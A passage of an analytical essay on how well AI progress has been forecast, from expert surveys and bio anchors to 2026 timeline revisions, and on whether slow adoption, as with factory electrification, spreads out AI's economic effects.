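| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
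| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |

(The Putnam is a contest for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.)

Alexander counts six milestones in the 2016 survey that came later than the median forecast and six that came sooner. For the 2022 survey, he counts nine that came sooner and none that came later. This difference is partly because he graded the forecasts in June 2023. The earliest median forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have come later than forecast.

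The 2022 respondents did badly by a fairer test, though. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 percent chance of happening as early as they did. If their probabilities had been accurate, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have happened when respondents gave them so little chance. The eight surprises were not independent, because ChatGPT reached five milestones at once when it came out three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

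Three of the other milestones had already been reached when the survey was done in 2022. For example, the program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027. So some of the error came from respondents not knowing what AI could already do.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard but possible task. He compares this to Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Between the two surveys, the date for the median milestone moved three years. It would have moved six years later if respondents always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they had fixed dates in mind.

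Answers about human-level AI depended heavily on the wording. In 2016, Grace asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2138. The date for every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

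Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by noting that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question Alexander quotes was about when machines *could be built* to do each job, which depends only on capability. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

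### Benchmarks and crowds

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. In 2022 he published the first year's results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
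| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading changes to the images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to pass 50 percent in 2025, which many people at the time thought too optimistic, but Google's Minerva model passed 50 percent in 2022. The forecasters overestimated progress on the test of misleading images. Both large errors were in forecasts about language models, and the two image and video forecasts were fairly close.

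Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and are scored for accuracy, has a long-running question on when a fairly modest kind of general AI will arrive. A single system must pass the SAT (the American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and convince judges that it is human. According to Alexander, the crowd's predicted date started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, rose by about 15 years and then plunged in April 2022. Many forecasters attributed the plunge to Google's PaLM, although PaLM mainly confirmed that larger models keep improving. The predicted date hardly changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

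The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the Metaculus crowd's record on yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The crowd beat the formula across 56 questions about AI, but its advantage was only about 70 percent as large as across all 1,373 questions. These particular AI questions may have been harder, so the result doesn't prove that AI in general is harder to forecast.

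### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when human-level AI would arrive instead of relying on intuition. In her report, she compared the computation needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, or *anchors*, such as the computation in a human brain. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. Her median estimate was 2052, which she revised to 2040 two years later.

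Nobody has yet built such an AI, so the predicted date can't be checked, but some of the inputs can. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post, draws on John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch AI data. The key quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of training computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the gain in efficiency from better methods, which she put at about 30 percent a year when it was about 200 percent.

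A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If human-level AI needs F times as much effective compute as the best model now has, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log(F) / log(g).

The post puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, so F is 10^12. The wait is 21.6 years at Cotra's growth rate and 11.7 years at the measured rate. Correcting only her assumption about algorithmic progress gives 13 years, so that assumption accounts for most of the difference.

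Cotra based her figure on the only recent study she knew of, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of 68 percent a year. She lowered the rate because she thought progress on a narrow task with a clear score would be faster than progress towards general AI. Using the study's rate unchanged in the calculation above gives 18 years, so her adjustment explains a bit less than half of the error from this input. The rest came from the study, because AlexNet's task was easy by then. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks, where more improvements remained to be found.

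When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the date moved to 2030. That date is still a forecast and doesn't show that the anchors are right, but the change does show that the model's precision was false. According to the post, Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated some important inputs as single numbers instead of ranges.

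A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that social pressure may have largely determined what date would sound reasonable, and that if one input had been different, Cotra would have adjusted another to keep her forecast near that date. The commenter points out that she attributed her 2022 revision mostly to further thought, and that it moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replies that she had little freedom to choose the input that mattered most, algorithmic progress, because only one suitable study was available. This answers the criticism for that input, but as the commenter notes, her 2022 revision changed several other parts of the model, so she had some room to adjust the result.

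### Forecasts that expected too much

In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 30 years late. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, but if that theorem wasn't important enough, the second prediction probably came true in 2026. In 1965, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was wrong by at least four decades.

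Simon's contemporaries were less confident. In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. AI Impacts records the median answer as 50 years, or 2022, with many respondents choosing either 20 years or more than 50 years. Those who chose 20 years were wrong, but the median was not bad for a forecast made half a century ahead, and it is unfair to cite the poll as an example of early hype.

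In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods are now over, and hospitals still want radiologists. The Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His forecast was about how well AI would read scans, but his advice to stop training radiologists concerned their whole job, which involves much more than reading images.

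Self-driving cars arrived later than their developers promised. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2026 its taxis were common in several American cities. Elon Musk's prediction was much less accurate. In 2019 he predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla's first service began in Austin in June 2025 with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

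Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In early 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic but not overall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the prediction clearly wrong in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. At the end of 2025, the group moved its dates back by about three years, to 2034 for superintelligence (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*). In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, for reasons given in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5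 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that little had changed.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if its researchers were the best in the world. Their forecasts had changed a great deal since August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

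Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent.

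The model gave a 4 percent chance to a result that now seems to have occurred, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly trust the measurement. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, which gives a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The first method depends heavily on the 1.7 figure, but the true value could be much lower, and outsiders can't check it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

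The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls that for a year and a half he had been one of the main people arguing that models were much less useful than they seemed because they lacked basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* quotes him on 13 November as expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). He gives the speed of AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason.

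The AI researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait, but he has shortened his forecast. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he defended an estimate of about 30 years for the full automation of remote work. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 by November 2026.

The most recent forecasts come from a larger and broader group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May, before most of the year's news. The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) expected it in 2047.

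### How much of the gap is definition

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
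| Institute's superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 (median) |
| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

These forecasts concern different events, but the differences don't explain the order of the dates. The institute's test is the easiest in one respect, because a 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than a top expert, but its other conditions are stricter. The AI must be for sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and cover at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every such job, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. Those conditions might add a few years but are unlikely to add twenty, particularly if AI is by then doing the research needed to make itself cheaper.

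The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 percent likely. A 50 percent chance overall therefore corresponds to 62.5 percent on the conditional forecast (0.5 / 0.8). That forecast reaches 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so the experts' overall median is probably in the late 2050s. Reports that quote 2050 without the condition make the panel's forecast seem earlier than it was.

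Quoting single dates can also exaggerate a disagreement. Erdil's date is 2040 and Kokotajlo's is 2027, but when both considered whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave about 20 percent and Kokotajlo more than 50. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability called for serious preparation. They still disagreed when using the same definition, but by much less than the 13 years between their dates suggests. Sarma and colleagues find the same in the wider literature, where people in the same organisation with the same data often disagree about dates.

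### Whether the errors have a pattern

Perhaps forecasters expect too little progress on benchmarks and too much in the real world. The forecasts for MATH, MMLU, the ChatGPT milestones, radiologists, robotaxis and laundry fit this idea. But in Steinhardt's contest AI did worse than forecast on misleading images, and in Grace's 2016 survey it took longer than expected to beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Forecasters have also expected too little real-world revenue and investment. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) reports that Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions for 2025 at the end of 2024, and that their main mistake was to expect too little revenue. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the total was heading for $650 billion to $700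 billion.

Matthews works for the foundation that commissioned Cotra's report, and he picks out forecasters already known to have done well. Still, revenue and investment are real-world outcomes, just as robotaxis are. The technologies that arrived late each needed more than a capable model. A robotaxi has to be safe in rare situations and have permission to drive, and a laundry robot needs dexterous hands. Revenue can grow as soon as customers find a model useful for something. The contrast between benchmarks and the real world is therefore a rough guide at best, and most of the examples on both sides are famous misses that people remember because they were large.

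Forecasters may also follow recent events too closely. The Metaculus crowd moved its date more than 20 years earlier after GPT-3, then restored 15 of those years for no obvious reason, which looks like overreaction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo has remarked that forecasters often revise around the time of a splashy event because it prompts them to think again, even when the event is not the reason for the change. The surveyed researchers followed events too little, and some missed ones that had already happened. Responding to news can be reasonable, so a revision suggests overreaction only when forecasters later reverse most of it, as the Metaculus crowd did after GPT-3.

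A third explanation is that forecasters do badly when they have no trend to extend. This fits the forecasts for MATH, where the only scores in 2021 were close to zero, and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which relied on one study of one old task. It doesn't fit the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which could extend the trend in METR's time horizons. On 20 April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

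The forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what METR's original doubling time of seven months implies, since 1.5 · 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4. METR's faster January estimate of 131 days implies 5.8 hours. The experts may have reached their figure differently, but they forecast as though the speedup had not happened or would not last. A trend helps only if the forecaster knows which part of it to extend, so having one probably reduces the error without removing it.

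### Revisions in one direction

Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict which way their next revision will go. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance today, but thinks that a year from now she has a 70 percent chance of saying 40 percent and a 30 percent chance of saying 10. The average of her future forecasts is 0.7 · 40 + 0.3 · 10 = 31 percent, so she should already say 31 percent. In general,

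p(now) = E[p(later)],

where E is the average over everything she might learn in the meantime. When forecasters revise in the same direction again and again, it suggests that each revision was too small.

Several of the records above show this pattern. The researchers' date for AI that can do every task went from 2061 to 2060 to 2047, Cotra's went from 2052 to 2040, and Erdil's moved more than a decade earlier in under two years. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that many of the revisions in November 2026 made up for earlier failures to revise. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months, and that METR largely confirmed it. His own view is more moderate than the AI Futures Project's, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

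His criticism may be right, but the same behaviour would be sensible for someone who distrusted company statements until an outsider had checked them. Chance can also produce a run of revisions in the same direction. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, five in a row will all go the same way one time in 16. When twenty forecasters revise after reading the same METR report, their revisions are much closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, especially in a community as small as the one Mother Jones describes.

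Forecasters have revised their AGI timelines in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tracks individual forecasters with good records. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Extrapolating from the 2023 and 2024 revisions would therefore have given the wrong direction for 2025. Tracking individuals is useful because a group's median can shift when its members change. In Grace's 2022 survey, only about 6 percent of respondents had also answered in 2016.

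The equation applies to probabilities, not to median dates, so even an unbiased forecaster's median date can drift predictably. Suppose human-level AI, if it has not arrived yet, always has a 2.3 percent chance of arriving in the next year. The median wait is then always 30 years, so a forecaster who makes no mistakes will move the date one year later every year until the AI arrives, as Platt's law describes. This drift is only towards later dates, so it can't explain why so many forecasters have moved theirs earlier.

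## Whether slow adoption spreads out the shock

AI that outperforms the best human researchers could arrive in 2027 and still change little outside the laboratory for years. Before an ability affects the economy, firms have to redesign work around it, regulators have to allow it, customers have to trust it and somebody has to pay for it. If these steps take decades, the change could be gradual even if capability passes the threshold quickly, and premise 2 would be wrong about the speed of the change.

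### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI's importance to that of electricity, but expect its transformative effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that both men reviewed in draft, sets out the four stages in their argument. Researchers invent a method, developers build it into products, people and firms adopt them, and organisations and laws then change so that the products can be used well. Narayanan and Kapoor call the last stage diffusion.

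Each stage takes time. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which is only part of a lawyer's work. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers often discover such problems only when people use the product. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human in three hours, whereas self-driving cars have taken two decades, partly because their developers had to learn from real roads.

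People may also adopt a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Institutions can be even slower to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

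They argue that most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so a better model can't remove them. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about their thesis, and the right test of it is AI's effects. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was far off.

AI adoption seems faster than it is because a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight. But almost a year after reasoning models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Early internet users had years to learn while prices fell, whereas AI users have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

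### Steam engines

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, reaches a similar conclusion from older cases in Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a hundred. Railways increased the demand for horses at first, because horses carried goods between the station and the farm. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will take decades.

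However, most of Crawford's reasons for the delay concern the steam engine's capability. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth and could not turn a wheel smoothly, so the best way to power a factory with one was to pump water uphill to drive a water wheel. The engine also wasted fuel and was far too heavy for a vehicle. The delay was the long slow phase that premise 2 describes, rather than a failure to use an engine that was already good enough. Crawford's reasons for expecting a slow AI transition included poor memory and planning, which are also limits of capability, and developers have been reducing them.

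### Electric motors

Factory electrification is better evidence for the slow view, because electric motors worked well long before they changed manufacturing. Edison's lamp dates from 1879 and his first central power stations from about 1881. David (1990) found that in 1899 electricity lit only 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the power capacity driving factory machinery. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

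*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factories that installed the first electric motors. A steam engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

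The large savings came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that usually meant building a new factory. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's explanation that replacing old plants was unprofitable while they still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs on many sites.

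When the change came, it was fast. Devine's figures imply that output per hour in American manufacturing rose 12 percent in the ten years to 1919 and 72 percent in the next ten. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. Employers had another reason to reorganise besides electricity, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, gives his estimate that electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

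So slow adoption delayed the effects of electricity for decades without making them gradual. Suppose a technology becomes good enough for a firm at date C, and the firm then takes time L to reorganise. The effect comes at E = C + L, and the spread of these dates across firms is

Var(E) = Var(C) + Var(L) + 2 · Cov(C, L),

where Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance. If every firm takes ten years, Var(L) is zero, and the effects come ten years later but just as suddenly. They spread out if some firms reorganise much faster than others. If the firms that could benefit first also wait longest, the covariance is negative and the effects can bunch together.

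Suppose electricity becomes worthwhile for one factory in 1895, another in 1905 and a third in 1915. If all three wait for cheap power and rebuild in 1922, twenty years of gradual improvement take effect in one year. Something like this happened in the 1920s, after the real price of utility electricity had fallen substantially and investment in new plants had picked up.

### The productivity J-curve

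Productivity statistics can also make a new technology look less useful than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the usual measure of productivity growth,

g_A = g_Y − s_K · g_K − s_N · g_N,

which is the growth of output minus the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of income. A firm that adopts a major technology spends much of its effort on training and new procedures. The statistics count the workers who do this, but mostly not what they create.

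Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10 percent, although the firm is building something valuable. The next year, all 100 workers use the new method and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28 percent, but the new method is only 15 percent more productive than the old one. The dip and later rise give the J-curve its name.

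Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimate that counting the hidden investment associated with computers and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. In the 2018 version of the paper, they assumed about $10 of hidden investment for every dollar spent on software, based on an earlier study of how the stock market valued firms. If investors overvalued those firms, the method counts the overvaluation as an asset. The adjustment also doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, because including hidden investment raises growth before the slowdown as well.

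Because of the J-curve, low productivity growth is weak evidence that AI is failing and equally weak evidence that a boom is coming, since firms that waste money on AI would also have low measured productivity.

### Why AI could spread faster

The main reply to the slow view is that software doesn't need new factories. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up about 0.25 percent of power capacity in American manufacturing in 1889, six years after a factory probably first used one. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, workers were using generative AI for at least 0.5 percent of their working hours. Power capacity and hours of use are different measures, but the comparison suggests that AI spread considerably faster at first.

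AI may also do some of the work of adoption. Electrification had to wait for enough people to learn how to design the new factories, but once a model can reorganise one firm's records, other firms can use the same model. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, and that firms that adopt it early could take customers from those that don't. But David saw an obstacle especially for computers, which is that a firm can put off redesigning its data and procedures indefinitely, because they don't wear out and need replacing as a steam engine does.

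Some effects of AI need only a few users. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in common software can harm people who have never used AI, and needs no regulator's approval or customer's trust. Slow adoption can make this shock worse, because every organisation that uses the software stays exposed until it installs a fix. AI companies can likewise use their own models for research long before hospitals or banks are ready to use them.

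### How widely businesses use AI

Surveys give different figures for how many businesses use AI because their questions differ. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened the question in its survey of American business establishments to cover AI in any business function (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026). The older question covered only AI used to produce goods and services, and its employment-weighted result was about 11 percent in late 2025 (Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*). Comparing the old and new figures would therefore greatly exaggerate growth.

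A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) study asked executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries whether their firm used any kind of AI (@IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026)). Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses whose owners had attended its training programme, which probably attracts ambitious owners (The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026)). Google examined how people used its AI services at work (Richter's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026)).

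| Source | What it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau, December 2026 report | US business establishments that use AI | 25% |
| NBER study, around the start of 2026 | US firms that use any kind of AI | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small businesses in its programme that use AI | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small businesses in its programme that have fully integrated AI | 15% |
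| Google, July 2026 | Tasks done with AI in the median occupation that uses it at all | 21% |

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between adoption and diffusion. Many firms use AI for something, but few have reorganised around it. The executives in the NBER study used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent didn't use it at all.

### Profits, output and jobs

Most firms report that AI has had little effect on their results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. That share includes companies where the effect was tiny. In the NBER study, 89 percent of firms reported no effect on productivity from 2023 to 2025, and the average gain across all firms was 0.29 percent. If the other 11 percent account for the whole average, their average gain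 was about 2.6 percent. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

AI has affected national output mainly through the work of building it rather than through its use. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. Investment in AI equipment was 2.1 percent of GDP above its 2022 level (UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026)), but most of the money went on imports.

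Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI debatable and not large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over two years. It reflects everything that affects productivity, so a small gain from AI could be hidden in it, but not a gain like the one in factories in the 1920s, when output per hour rose more than 5 percent a year.

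The effect on total employment also looks small. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that firms did not refill. It also depends on what employers choose to announce, which varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Goldman's model estimated AI's net effect in the affected industries at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in June.

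The evidence on young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean AI eliminated 19 percent of their jobs. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number of workers. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

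Hiring can fall sharply before total employment changes much. If 10 percent of an occupation's workers leave each year and employers replace only half of them, employment falls by 5 percent in a year, but openings fall by half. Experienced workers might hardly notice a change that makes it much harder for graduates to get a first job.

### Code at Anthropic

AI companies have adopted their own models much faster than other firms. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times its 2024 level. These figures measure the amount of code, not its value, and engineers still directed and reviewed much of the work.

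METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before is a better measure of the effect than the 45-fold increase in code. Research probably sped up less than code output because researchers also need computing power, experiments and good ideas. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that removing one bottleneck leaves the others in place.

But even a doubling is a large effect, and it didn't depend on the other three quarters of American businesses starting to use AI. It also weakens their 2025 claim that AI was nowhere close to improving itself, which was the development they thought most likely to prove them wrong. If faster research produces much better models, firms with slow procedures will have more unused capability when they reorganise.

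### Why an average can hide a sudden change

Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world in 2027 to look much like it did in 2025. As of December 2026, they are right about national productivity and total employment. Their reasons also remain strong where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a person to take responsibility. They are wrong about AI research at the leading companies, and national averages are weak evidence about individual occupations.

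In a hypothetical economy with 100 occupations of equal size, AI becomes good enough each year to replace half the workers in two more occupations, and employers replace them within twelve months. The economy loses 1 percent of its original jobs every year for fifty years, but the workers in any one occupation see no change for years and then lose half their jobs within a single year. Workers in Kodak's film factories had a similar experience when film sales collapsed and most of the economy carried on as usual.

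AI use is uneven enough to make this a realistic concern. In Google's study, people used AI for more than 75 percent of tasks in only 3 percent of occupations, including software testing. Over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with 25 percent of all businesses. Goldman Sachs found weakness concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs (People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026)). If occupations with 3 percent of all workers lost a third of their jobs in a year, total employment would fall by only 1 percent, and growth elsewhere could hide that decline.

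An average over several years can hide sudden changes too. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years (IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026)). Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year. But the bank's economists warn that displacement by earlier technologies tended to speed up in recessions, when firms were already cutting costs. If half of the 15 million were displaced during a two-year recession, AI would displace 3.75 million people in each of those years.

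*Automation As Colonization Wave*, an essay on Gwern's website, offers an explanation for such surges. Existing companies are so thoroughly organised around human workers that they can't easily use new technology, even when it has been good enough for years. A crisis can then force many firms to reorganise and adopt it at once.

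## Why warnings are discounted, and how to use one without a date

A firm that reorganises only in a crisis has often heard a warning years earlier. According to premise 5, it did nothing because earlier promises had failed and discredited the people who kept repeating them. But people also ignore warnings from authors who have never been wrong. A warning can get lost among many others, lack a date, or cost too much to act on. People also later forget warnings they heard and did not act on.

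### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* describes how a warning gets lost. Before Japan attacked the American naval base in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and several reports pointed towards war. Other reports suggested that Japan would attack the Soviet Union, or move only into South-East Asia. Wohlstetter calls the evidence that pointed towards the coming attack *signals*, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it *noise*.

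Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American commanders were given roughly the right date but prepared for the wrong event. On 27 November, ten days before the attack, the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a war warning to expect a Japanese move within days. It listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. The army commander in Hawaii, whom Washington also warned that day, prepared for sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

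Even a careful analyst can pass on more false warnings than true ones. Suppose a company hears 50 warnings of disruption, of which two are right. Its analyst flags 90 percent of the true warnings but also 20 percent of the false ones. On average, managers then receive 1.8 true warnings and 9.6 false ones, so about five in six of the warnings that reach them are wrong.

### What people remember afterwards

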